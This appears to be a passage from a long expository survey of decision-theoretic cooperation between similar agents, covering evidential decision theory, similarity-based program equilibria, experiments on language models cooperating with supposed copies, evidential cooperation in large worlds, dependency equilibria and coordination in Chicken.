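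He doesn't claim that conditioning guarantees cooperation. Agents with little computing power might approximate EDT so badly that they overlook the correlation, or they might consider only the causal effects of their acts because these are easier to compute. Agents that start from simple principles and improve over time might also end up with little in common. He also doesn't think that any neutral measure of performance favours EDT. He claims only that someone who wants an updateless theory that cooperates with similar opponents has a reason to prefer the evidential version.

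### Shared reasoning and shared beliefs

Two players who follow the same decision theory may still form beliefs about each other in different ways. Jim Buhler gives the example of John and Arif, who both follow EDT. John believes that their decisions are linked and Arif does not, so only John has a reason to cooperate.

Buhler concludes that two players' decisions are linked only if the players have compatible decision theories, linked methods of forming beliefs, and compatible evidence. Their methods are linked if similar inputs would lead them to similar beliefs in their situation and neither player can change methods alone. An agent who accepts superrational reasoning should cooperate if she is confident enough that these conditions hold. How confident she has to be depends on the payoffs.

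A reader of Buhler's post did not see why the methods mattered. Suppose Alice and Bob use completely different methods and evidence to form their beliefs, but happen to arrive at the same ones. Both apply the same decision algorithm to those beliefs, which include the belief that they share the same beliefs and algorithm. The reader thought that they should still cooperate. In practice, agents usually need similar methods and evidence to reach beliefs like these.

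Buhler answered with a case in which Bob is a program that always cooperates. If Alice believes that their decisions are linked, she cooperates too, but the match is a coincidence. Her belief does not create a link, because Bob would have cooperated even if she had defected. In the notation above, she takes *d* to be 0 when it is 1.

But this is not a counterexample to the reader's case, because the original Alice and Bob correctly believe that they use the same decision algorithm. Buhler's Alice is wrong about that, since a program that always cooperates does not apply her algorithm. If the belief is true, both players' acts are outputs of the same function on the same input, so a supposition about that output is a supposition about both acts.

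The methods matter again if Alice imagines *believing* something different. If she had concluded that she should not trust Bob, she might have acted differently while he acted the same, because he formed his beliefs by another method. Buhler considers this kind of change, whereas the reader holds the beliefs fixed and varies only the decision. The reader conceded only that Alice must not be able to adjust her own beliefs so that she defects while Bob still cooperates. By the end of the exchange, Buhler suspected that they mostly agreed but were using different definitions.

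Another reader questioned whether two CDT agents could be linked, since both defect anyway. Buhler replied that a CDT agent is linked to its exact copy even though it ignores the link when it decides. Two unrelated CDT agents also defect every time, but Buhler regards that as coincidence. The two pairs' records would look identical, because neither pair ever cooperates and so nobody observes how the other player would respond to cooperation.

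### Programs that see only a score

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving their programs evidence of similarity. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which two players each submit a program. Each program sees a single number that measures how different the two programs are, but not the other program's code.

In the main example, a player who cooperates gives the other player 3, and a player who defects gives herself 1. Each player therefore gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4. Each player chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus noise drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 for each program.

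If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the noise never exceeds 1, and both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers her threshold by a small amount *x*:

1. The gap between the thresholds is now *x*, so both programs see higher numbers.
2. Her own program defects with probability 2*x*, because the numbers have risen by *x* and her threshold has fallen by *x*.
3. The other program defects with probability *x*, because only the numbers have changed.
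4. She gains 2*x* from her own defections and loses 3*x* from the other's, so she is worse off by *x*.

Raising her threshold does not help either, since it also widens the gap. The pair of thresholds is therefore a Nash equilibrium. As with the programs that read each other's code, the players who submit the programs can reason causally. Changing a threshold changes the score, which changes what the other program does, so Kollin's objection does not apply. The programs still cooperate most of the time when their thresholds are close but not equal. With thresholds of 1 and 0.9, they cooperate 90% and 80% of the time.

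Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. With this kind of noise, the players are in equilibrium if both choose thresholds of 0 or below, or if both choose the same threshold between 0 and 1. If both choose one half, for example, each program cooperates half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a suitable score can support every outcome that full access to code can support, as long as each player gets more than the other could limit her to. Their proof uses a rather artificial score, which is "similar" for one prescribed pair of programs and "different" for any departure from it. Such a score can support an unequal outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

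More natural scores rule this out in some games. Suppose the score treats the players alike, no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does, and a high score gives little information about the other program. Suppose also that the game is symmetric and each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. Then any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Hofstadter's payoffs don't add up in this way, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

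To test whether programs could learn to cooperate this way, the researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a harder version of the game, in which cooperating and defecting were complicated functions that the networks had to learn. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. The networks in each pair took turns, each improving its own payoff against the current version of the other.

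From random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, and none of the 26 runs produced a cooperative equilibrium. A network gains nothing by responding to the score unless the other already does, so neither starts. The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. In 26 of 28 runs, the pretrained pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other.

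The score in this experiment was the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. Two networks with different weights but identical outputs would therefore look like copies. Only the closeness of the policies matters in this game, so the designers need not ask whether the networks reach their outputs in the same way.

### Language models that are told they are alike

The question is now practical because many deployed agents run on the same language model or on models with similar training. Most experiments so far have varied what a model is told about the other player.

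In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had two AI models play a 20-round game in which each player receives 10 points a round and can put any number of them into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the contributor. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself, by name. In the first two studies, neither model was actually playing itself. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, for 100 games under each of nine pairs of instructions.

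In the first study, the false label reduced average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points a round when both models were told to put collective welfare first, and raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both were told to maximise their own payoff. These effects mostly shrank to less than a point in the second study, which reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasoning. Neither study had a model play with a copy of itself, so they measured only the effect of believing in a copy. A third study had four instances of one model play together, again with and without the label.

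In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the effects of identity and correlation in over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. The apparent self-recognition was therefore an inference about correlated policies.

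Models may also infer similarity without a label. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on foundation models consistently settle into cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. Their explanation is that an agent uncertain about its own algorithm can treat its deliberation as evidence about a partner that has behaved similarly. The paper extends the theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which lets an agent's predictions of other agents' current actions depend on its own current action.

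The most detailed results come from Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told nine models that another agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled ten decisions at each level. The models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that paid each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

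Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When similarity was mentioned, six models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of decisions, and never cooperated above that level.

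By the matching calculation, these payoffs require *m* to exceed 75%. But in their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the percentage as the chance that the other player would copy their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*m* and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash switched sharply at about that point. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other cooperated, three models cooperated almost fully from 10–30% similarity onwards. That fits the copying calculation, which gives a threshold of 20%, much better than the matching calculation, which gives 60%.

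Knowing that two players will make the same choice does not settle which choice they will make. At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting dominates, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. This prediction was consistent with the stated similarity, but the reasoning never compared mutual defection with mutual cooperation.

The wording also mattered. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of *difference*, Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that supposedly measured agreement on random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how anyone plays. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded those scores, though they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

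Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented percentages with measured ones. They gave five models the same 150 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, and scored each pair by how often their answers agreed. These scores were low, and models that saw them defected almost every time, for an average payoff of 1.02. The researchers also had each model read the other's answers and explanations and judge the similarity itself. The models' own scores were much higher, and with those the average payoff rose to 1.62. The models, their test answers and any real link between their decisions were the same in both cases, and only the similarity score in the prompt differed.

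## Distant agents that want different things

Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that agents who reason alike but want different things can cooperate even if they live too far apart ever to interact. The proposal is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

The argument for cooperating with distant agents starts from the idea that the universe is probably vast or infinite, and so contains many agents who think about strange decision problems much as humans do. Some of them care about what happens in distant places, so an agent here can serve their values without sending them anything. If she serves their values, she has evidence that agents who reason like her are serving hers too.

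Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. Reducing it further would gain her 1 unit of utility, but she could instead create a society rich in art and science, which would be worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has plenty of it and is surrounded by suffering that she could easily relieve. If their reasoning is linked, both do better when each takes the opportunity that the other values.

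Oesterheld applies the argument to distant agents because people on Earth usually know too much about each other for it to work. In one of his stories, a player in a twenty-person game has decided to cooperate. Then a postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. She can now learn almost nothing more about their choices from her own, so she defects, and so does everyone else who hears such a prediction. Nobody has this kind of information about distant civilisations.

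In the simplest case, *n* agents are certain to make the same choice. Each can produce *b* units for her own values, or *c* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the group. If all of them help, each agent expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc* units, so helping is better when *kc* exceeds *b*. This condition doesn't depend on agents outside the group. An agent may also help others who could never help her, since she may benefit from agents she cannot reach.

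### The same reasoning and different acts

Suppose Alice values only apples and Bob values only pears. Alice can make one apple or three pears, and Bob can make one pear or three apples. The table shows how many apples Alice gets and how many pears Bob gets.

| | Bob makes 1 pear | Bob makes 3 apples |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice makes 1 apple** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Alice makes 3 pears** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

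If each serves the other's values, both get 3 instead of 1. Alice then makes pears and Bob makes apples, although they reason the same way. Their shared policy, "make what the other values", gives different acts for different values, just as the best policies in Dai's game gave different answers for different numbers.

Now suppose Alice takes the link between them to mean "we perform the same act". She predicts that if she makes apples, Bob will too, which would give her 4 and him 0. If she makes pears, she predicts that he will too, which would give her 0 and him 4. So she makes her one apple. But if Bob reasons the same way, he makes pears, expecting 4. Each then makes what they value and gets 1. They are right that they reason alike, but because they value different things, the same reasoning leads them to different acts.

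### One weighted sum for everyone

Most opportunities do not match up so neatly. Oesterheld's compromise strategy is for every agent to maximise the same weighted sum of all the agents' utility functions. He relies on a theorem, going back to John Harsanyi, that a compromise is equivalent to some weighted sum if it always values one prospect at least as highly as another when every agent does. When each agent's utility is a sum of contributions from different places, each agent can maximise her own part of the weighted sum without knowing what the others are doing. This fails for some values, such as wanting the average happiness in the universe to be high.

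Suppose Alice and Bob in the example share a weighted sum in which one apple counts as much as *w* pears. Alice then makes pears if *w* is below 3, and Bob makes apples if *w* is above 1/3, so any *w* between 1/3 and 3 gives each of them 3. If *w* is above 3, both make apples, and Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 0. The "same act" prediction would therefore be correct for two agents who shared a sum strongly biased towards Alice.

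If each instead gives their own good more than three times the weight of the other's, they each get only 1 again. Oesterheld therefore argues against favouring one's own values. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) proves a related result for utilities that add up across places. If the agents' trade-offs vary smoothly and they maximise different sums, they could always have made someone better off without making anyone worse off.

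The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights are arbitrary, because multiplying one agent's utility function by 100 can change the compromise even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1 removes this problem but can make the compromise unattractive. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire would devote half her resources to a beggar's wishes and get little in return. He suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. He admits this is incomplete, because it still compares different agents' utilities and does not settle the baseline for measuring gains. He also thinks agents who contribute more resources should perhaps gain more.

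Suppose Bob can make only two apples instead of three, and both agents can divide their effort. If each spends all their effort on the other, Alice gets 2 apples and Bob gets 3 pears, for gains of 1 and 2. To equalise the gains, Alice can spend a quarter of her effort on apples, which gives her 2.25 apples and Bob 2.25 pears. This plan maximises a weighted sum only if an apple counts as much as three pears. But at that weight, every way of dividing Alice's effort gives the same sum, so maximising it doesn't single out this plan. Oesterheld finds the same problem when three players divide cakes of two flavours. Unless there are ties, maximising a sum with fixed weights gives all of each flavour to one player, so at least one player gets nothing.

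Agents may also agree on weights before learning that their positions are unequal. In another of his examples, two agents will each control part of a distant machine that makes cakes of a single flavour. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will be able to send herself some cake or send the other agent 20% more. Suppose the flavours are equally likely, each agent can send herself one cake, and a cake is worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other.

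| Plan | Strawberry lover if the cake is vanilla | Vanilla lover if the cake is vanilla | Average for each before they know the flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep one's own cake** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Equal weights throughout** | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| **Choose new weights after learning the flavour, so that both gain** | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Equal weights are best before anyone knows which flavor the machine will make, but once it turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better by keeping her cake. Oesterheld recommends sticking with the weights that were best beforehand, as an updateless agent would.

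### Dependency equilibria

An agent could in principle apply evidential decision theory (EDT) directly, without a compromise function. Oesterheld uses the function because the conditional expectations that EDT needs are hard to work out when the agents' positions differ. Spohn's older model, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, takes these expectations as given and describes two players by a single probability distribution *p* over combinations of their acts. The probabilities represent beliefs, not deliberate randomising, and the definition does not refer to algorithms or policies.

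If *u* is the first player's utility function, her act *a* has the conditional expected utility

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b* ∣ *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the other player's acts *b*. Roughly, *p* is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that has positive probability maximises this quantity for the player who performs it. Robert Aumann's better-known *correlated equilibrium* also allows the players' acts to be correlated, but it asks whether a player could gain by changing her act while the other's stayed the same. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

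The rough definition has a gap. If *p* gives mutual cooperation probability 1, nobody ever defects, and working out *p*(*b* ∣ defect) means dividing by zero. Spohn therefore requires a sequence of distributions *p*₁, *p*₂, … that meets these conditions:

- Every *pᵣ* gives every combination of acts a positive probability.
- The sequence converges to *p*.
- For each player, if an act *a* has positive probability under *p*, then lim EU*ᵣ*(*a*) ≥ lim EU*ᵣ*(*a*′) for every alternative *a*′.

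Mutual cooperation meets this definition. With Hofstadter's payoffs, let *pᵣ* assign probability 1/*r* to mutual defection, 1/*r*² to each of the two mixed outcomes, and the rest to mutual cooperation. A player who defects then expects the other to cooperate with probability 1/(*r* + 1), so the expected payoff from defecting is 1 + 4/(*r* + 1).

| *r* | Both cooperate | Each mixed outcome | Both defect | EU(cooperate) | EU(defect) |
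|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.966 | 1.364 |
| **100** | 0.9898 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.9997 | 1.040 |
| **1,000** | 0.998998 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 2.999997 | 1.004 |
| **Limit** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If each player cooperates independently with probability 1/*r*, cooperating is worth 3/*r* and defecting is worth 1 + 4/*r*. As *r* grows, these values tend to 0 and 1. More generally, Spohn observes that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

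Other equilibria lie between these two. Spohn's version of the game gives a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose the players both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. A cooperator then has a 75% chance of meeting a cooperator and a defector has a 25% chance, so both acts have an expected payoff of 1.5. Similar distributions give every expected payoff from 1 to 2.

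The definition therefore allows cooperation but does not require it. Spohn argues that fully rational players would choose mutual cooperation because it is the best dependency equilibrium for both of them. He acknowledges that many games have several equilibria for which no other equilibrium is better for everyone, which makes it difficult for the players to select one.

The definition does exclude some outcomes from equilibrium. Alice and Bob cannot both make apples, because Bob would get 0, when making a pear would guarantee him at least 1. So the "same act" prediction fails in Spohn's model, even though the model doesn't describe how Alice and Bob reason.

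Later mathematical work has changed the limit condition, and therefore which outcomes count as dependency equilibria. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, let the sequence include negative and even complex numbers in place of probabilities. These numbers cannot represent anyone's beliefs, but they make it easier to study the equilibria as solutions of polynomial equations. Allowing them also admits the two outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player exploits the other. In the paper's version of the game, the exploited player gets −10, when defecting would have given her at least −5. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter definition that has the opposite fault of excluding some Nash equilibria.

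### Choosing a compromise by bargaining

Treutlein extends Spohn's definition to many agents who are uncertain about one another's values, and adds a theory of bargaining to choose among the possible compromises. Distant agents cannot negotiate, but if a few plausible principles single out one bargain, agents who think alike might all arrive at it independently.

Treutlein favours the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over a *disagreement point*, the outcome without a compromise. In the original Alice and Bob example, each gets 1 at the disagreement point and 3 under the Nash solution. If Bob can make only two apples, the Nash solution gives Alice 2 and Bob 3, whereas Oesterheld's equal-gains rule gave each of them 2.25. Changing the units of anyone's utility does not affect the Nash solution.

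Treutlein also objects to setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utility to have the same variance, a method Oesterheld considered promising. In Treutlein's counterexample, one agent can give up 1 unit of utility to spare a second agent a loss of 3 units. The second agent is already doing what is best for both, so she has nothing to offer in return. Maximizing the rescaled sum still requires the first agent to make the sacrifice, which leaves her worse off than with no compromise.

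Whether cooperation is worthwhile can also depend on the number of agents. In one example, an agent can produce 3 units for her own values alone, or 2 units each for her own values and a second set. Every other agent is equally likely to hold either set, and agents with the same values always act alike. With *m* other agents, universal cooperation gives her 2 + 2*m* units, and universal defection gives her an expected 3 + 1.5*m*. Cooperation is worse for her with one other agent, equally good with two, and better with more. With ten others, it gives her 22 units instead of 18.

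Agents gain less from the compromise if each thinks the other's values are rare. When utility grows with the square root of resources, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability that each agent assigns to the other's values. With logarithmic utility, the gains shrink more slowly as that probability falls.

The condition for a dependency equilibrium rules out little. Treutlein's version of Spohn's result shows that any definite plan qualifies if it gives every agent at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution qualifies if the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium, but so do many other compromises. Even a bargain based on threats can qualify. In one of Treutlein's games, such a bargain gives a player 2.75, although she would get 3 in the Nash equilibrium. It is still a dependency equilibrium because the players may believe that anyone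 who departs from the bargain will meet the threatened response.

Treutlein raises several further problems. It is unclear what the disagreement point should be when nobody is bargaining. Some agents may also prefer to cooperate in a smaller group. In a three-player example, the Nash solution gives two players about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Finally, the model assumes finitely many agents, but the universe most likely to contain enough of them is infinite.

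The conditional beliefs themselves pose a deeper difficulty. To judge what Bob would do if she made pears, Alice must work out how someone like Bob reasons about someone like her, while Bob is trying to do the same. Treutlein concludes that the agents cannot settle their beliefs before choosing, because forming those beliefs already requires them to make choices. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, connected this problem with his doubts that the proposal has practical implications for humans.

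### Where the correlation comes from

Spohn recognised that dependency equilibria look causally mysterious, since each player's act seems to depend on the other's. He answers that the players' *decisions* may influence each other as they form over time, even though neither *act* affects the other. Distant agents' decisions can't influence each other in this way. Treutlein deliberately leaves the nature of the dependence out of the model, but in a footnote attributes it to the similarity of the agents' decision algorithms and situations.

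Leaving the algorithm out lets an evidential decision theorist use the model without logical counterfactuals. The model also applies equally to agents who run different programs, as long as their acts are evidence about each other, and it can represent agents whose acts are linked because both consult the same computation.

But the definition requires only that *some* suitable sequence exist, whether or not it describes the actual agents. Two exact copies that deliberate and cooperate have the same distribution *p* as two unrelated one-line programs that always cooperate, so *p* is a dependency equilibrium for both pairs. The sequence in the table suits the copies, but a player facing a one-line program needs one in which the other player cooperates whatever she does. She cannot determine from *p* alone which sequence to use.

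With more than two players, we also have to specify which of them are linked. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) does this with a graph that has a point for each player and lines to encode the dependencies. A typical game has few Nash equilibria and many dependency equilibria, and the graph narrows this gap. But a line shows only that two players' acts may be related, not whether the players are copies or have merely behaved alike so far.

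That difference matters when circumstances change. If Alice knows that she and Bob are linked because they reason alike, she can predict that the link will disappear if someone replaces his program with one that always makes pears. If she has only a distribution over their past acts, she needs a new distribution, which she can't work out from the old one.

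## Separately built agents that need one joint policy

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must drive straight or swerve. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Bob drives straight | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice drives straight** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Suppose Alice and Bob were built by different designers and cannot communicate. They need to arrive at the same equilibrium only by reasoning about each other.

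### Committing, randomising and sharing a coin

If Bob knows that Alice has committed to driving straight, he does best to swerve, and she gets 4. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before the other does. If both commit before finding out about each other, they crash and each get 0.

They could randomise instead. If Bob drives straight with probability *s*, Alice expects 4(1 − *s*) from driving straight and *s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 2 − *s* from swerving. These are equal when *s* is 2/3. If both drive straight with that probability, neither can gain by changing alone, and each averages 4/3. They crash in 4 games out of 9.

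Two copies with separate random number generators could do better because, unlike separately built agents, each could assume that *s* is the same for both. Each copy would then expect 2 + *s* − 3*s*², which is highest at *s* = 1/6.

Now suppose both drivers see the same coin flip. On heads Alice drives straight and Bob swerves, and on tails they do the reverse. They never crash, and each averages 2.5. Neither gains by disobeying, because a driver who is supposed to swerve would get 0 instead of 1 by going straight, and a driver who is supposed to go straight would get 2 instead of 4 by swerving. The plan is therefore a correlated equilibrium in Aumann's sense.

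| How they play | Average for each | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Both commit to driving straight** | 0 | always |
| **Independent randomising, in equilibrium** | 1.33 | 4 in 9 |
| **Copies that randomise separately** | 2.08 | 1 in 36 |
| **Shared coin** | 2.5 | never |

The coin helps only if both drivers agree on which of them drives straight on heads and which on tails. If each takes heads to mean "I drive straight", they crash on heads and both swerve on tails, for an average payoff of 1. They would have done better to ignore the coin and randomise independently.

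### Why an updateless agent coordinates only with itself

An agent running UDT1.1 coordinates its instances by using a single prior to choose one policy for all of them. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that this method does not extend to separate agents. It is reasonable to assume that one agent's instances share a prior, but there is no good reason to assume that separate agents do.

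In practice, people's beliefs roughly agree because everyone has learned a lot from long experience of the same world. But an updateless agent sets aside what it has learned, which removes the main reason to expect agreement. Demski raises the same objection to moral theories that ask people to choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance. People who are ignorant enough may construct different veils, and they can't check whether their veils match without using knowledge they are supposed to set aside.

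In a simple model, what a driver commits to depends on her prior about the other driver. Suppose each driver must commit either to driving straight or to swerving. Each thinks the other will respond to her commitment with probability *r*, and will drive straight regardless with probability 1 − *r*. Committing to drive straight is worth 4*r*. Committing to swerve is worth 1, because either kind of opponent will then drive straight. So a driver commits to driving straight if *r* is above one quarter.

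| Alice's *r* | Bob's *r* | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.5 | both drive straight | 0, 0 |
| **0.5** | 0.1 | Alice drives straight, Bob swerves | 4, 1 |
| **0.1** | 0.1 | both swerve | 2, 2 |

The drivers follow the same procedure in every row but reach three different joint policies. They can crash even when they have the same value of *r*, because neither considers it possible that the other driver is making the same calculation.

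An updateless agent has the advantage over an ordinary updateful one. Game theorists usually assume that players can find out each other's strategies. If Alice, an updateless agent, will drive straight whatever happens in a game of chicken, an updateful driver who finds this out has to swerve. Alice can also adopt a policy of never giving way to bullies, which makes bullying her pointless.

Two updateless agents lose this advantage, because each tries to settle its policy before taking the other's into account. Demski compares this to writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking. Agents with other decision theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess what the other agent will do.

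Each updateless agent wants to understand how the other's behaviour depends on its own, and to fix its policy first so that the other has to respond. As Demski notes, deciding early always looks better if the options include deciding later. Two such agents therefore end up in a *commitment race*, which he describes as a race to make "the most uninformed decision".

The race also makes the decision harder and leaves less time for it. A driver has two acts, so there are 2² = 4 policies for responding to the other driver's act, 2⁴ = 16 for responding to the other driver's choice among those four policies, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for responding to the other driver's choice among those sixteen.

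### FairBot's imaginary rounds

Demski observes that in most accounts, players learn to reach the same equilibrium by playing repeatedly, or by imagining that they do, which game theorists call *fictitious play*. But players who learn this way are in effect playing a repeated game, and by the folk theorem such games have many equilibria, some of them very bad. In repeated Chicken, it is an equilibrium for the drivers to take turns and average 2.5 each, but also for Alice to always drive straight and Bob to always swerve.

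Programs that search for proofs seem to escape this, since two FairBots cooperate without any earlier interaction. Demski thinks they are in effect playing a repeated game. One can work out what such programs do by evaluating their definitions over a series of imaginary rounds. In any round, "P has a proof" counts as true if P was true in all the earlier rounds. The programs' actual behaviour is the result that eventually stops changing from round to round.

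FairBot searches for a proof that the other program cooperates. It cooperates in the first round because there is no earlier round to count against such a proof. It then keeps cooperating until the other program defects once, after which it defects forever. In repeated games this strategy is called Grim Trigger.

| Round | FairBot and FairBot | FairBot and DefectBot | FairBot and a program that cooperates unless it proves defection |
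|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | both cooperate | FairBot cooperates, DefectBot defects | FairBot cooperates, the other defects |
| **2** | both cooperate | both defect | FairBot defects, the other cooperates |
| **3 onwards** | both cooperate | both defect | FairBot defects, the other cooperates |

The final column matches the outcome when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The method also gives the right answer for two programs of CupodBot's kind. Both defect in the first round, which confirms what each is trying to prove, so they keep defecting in every later round.

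Demski concludes that even these programs learn from a kind of experience, though the experience is only logical. If so, agents have to update on something to coordinate. He presents this as an intuition and is not confident that the analogy is good.

The rounds also depend on both FairBots using the same rules of proof, or rules that are close enough, so that they start from the same first round. Similarly, two learners who imagined different histories could settle into incompatible habits, such as both driving straight.

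### No best player

One reader of Demski's post doubted that an agent could be exploited for thinking more. An updateless agent swerves when it meets a madman who will drive straight whatever happens. But if a clever opponent turns himself into a madman to exploit this, the agent's response also affects whether he would have done so, and crashing into him removes the incentive for the trick.

The reader proposed a program that takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove it will get. In Chicken, the program swerves unless it can prove the other driver will. Someone then asked what a human should do against this program if it had enough computing power to simulate the human. The human should drive straight. The program will find this out, compare a payoff of 1 for swerving with 0 for crashing, and swerve. The reader conceded that this was right.

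As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the weaker player gains from being easy to predict, because once the program has proved what the human will do, it treats that act as fixed.

Slepnev responded that games with several players have no best player. Which player does best depends on who else exists, and so does any theory for choosing the best player. Another participant supported this by arguing that if a game has several equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent. In Chicken, for example, driving straight earns the most against a driver who swerves and the least against one who doesn't.

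Demski agreed, but pointed out that no strategy is best in every environment for a single agent either, and decision theory can still identify the best one given the agent's uncertainty. He wanted a theory of games that did the same, with no special rules for reasoning about other agents. The usual idea of equilibrium falls short because it assumes the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

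One reply was that game theory needs no assumptions about reasoning. It applies to side-blotched lizards, which have three competing mating strategies and presumably don't deliberate about them. On this view, game theory limits what any decision theory can achieve, since no player can escape a bad equilibrium by reasoning on her own. That is true of the crash-prone equilibrium in Chicken, but it doesn't settle how players might escape it together.

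### Shared randomness without a shared coin

Players can need something like the coin even when they want the same outcome. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, two players each choose X or Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X and *u* if both choose Y, where *u* is between 0 and 2. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Each player observes *u* with their own small error.

The obvious policy is to choose Y when *u* looks larger than 1. But if *u* is very close to 1, one player may see 0.999 and the other 1.001. No other policy avoids the problem if the players randomise independently:

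1. Because of the errors, the probability that a player chooses Y changes smoothly as *u* rises from 0 to 2.
2. If that probability is at least one half when *u* is 0, or at most one half when *u* is 2, the players do badly there.
3. Otherwise it must equal one half for some value in between. At that value, they match only half the time, whatever the other player does.

At some value of *u*, then, the players get at least half a unit less than the best available payoff. A shared random number nearly removes this loss. Suppose it sets a threshold between 1 and 1.1, and each player chooses Y if the value they see is above the threshold. If the errors are at most 0.001, the threshold falls between the two observed values at most 2% of the time, and the players lose less than 0.05 on average, whatever *u* is.

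A commenter objected that the randomness is not essential, because a fixed threshold would nearly always work unless somebody who knew it chose *u* to cause trouble. On this view, the players benefit from having information that an adversary lacks. The post's reply was that a guarantee for *every* value of *u* does require a random choice.

A fixed rule, such as the driver from the north always going first, would also prevent crashes in Chicken. The coin's advantage is that both drivers have a reason to accept it before the flip, when each expects a payoff of 2.5.

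Distant agents cannot watch the same coin toss, so they could use a digit of pi that both can compute. Alice could drive straight if the digit is even, and Bob if it is odd. This works if both choose which digit to use before either knows its value. If they compute some digits first, Alice has a reason to favour an even one and Bob an odd one.

### A procedure that belongs to neither agent

A proposal that starts from a similar idea appears to come from Vladimir Nesov, who also took part in the discussion of Dai's game. In accounts of acausal coordination, Alice usually models Bob while Bob models Alice, so each has to understand a system that contains them both. In this proposal, they instead both model a much simpler computation, R, and let it influence what they do.

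Any computation that plays this role is a *contract*. If it is also an agent that can examine a situation and decide what should happen, it is an *adjudicator*. Laws, social norms and moral principles do something similar for people. Each governs only a narrow part of behaviour, in the same way for many people.

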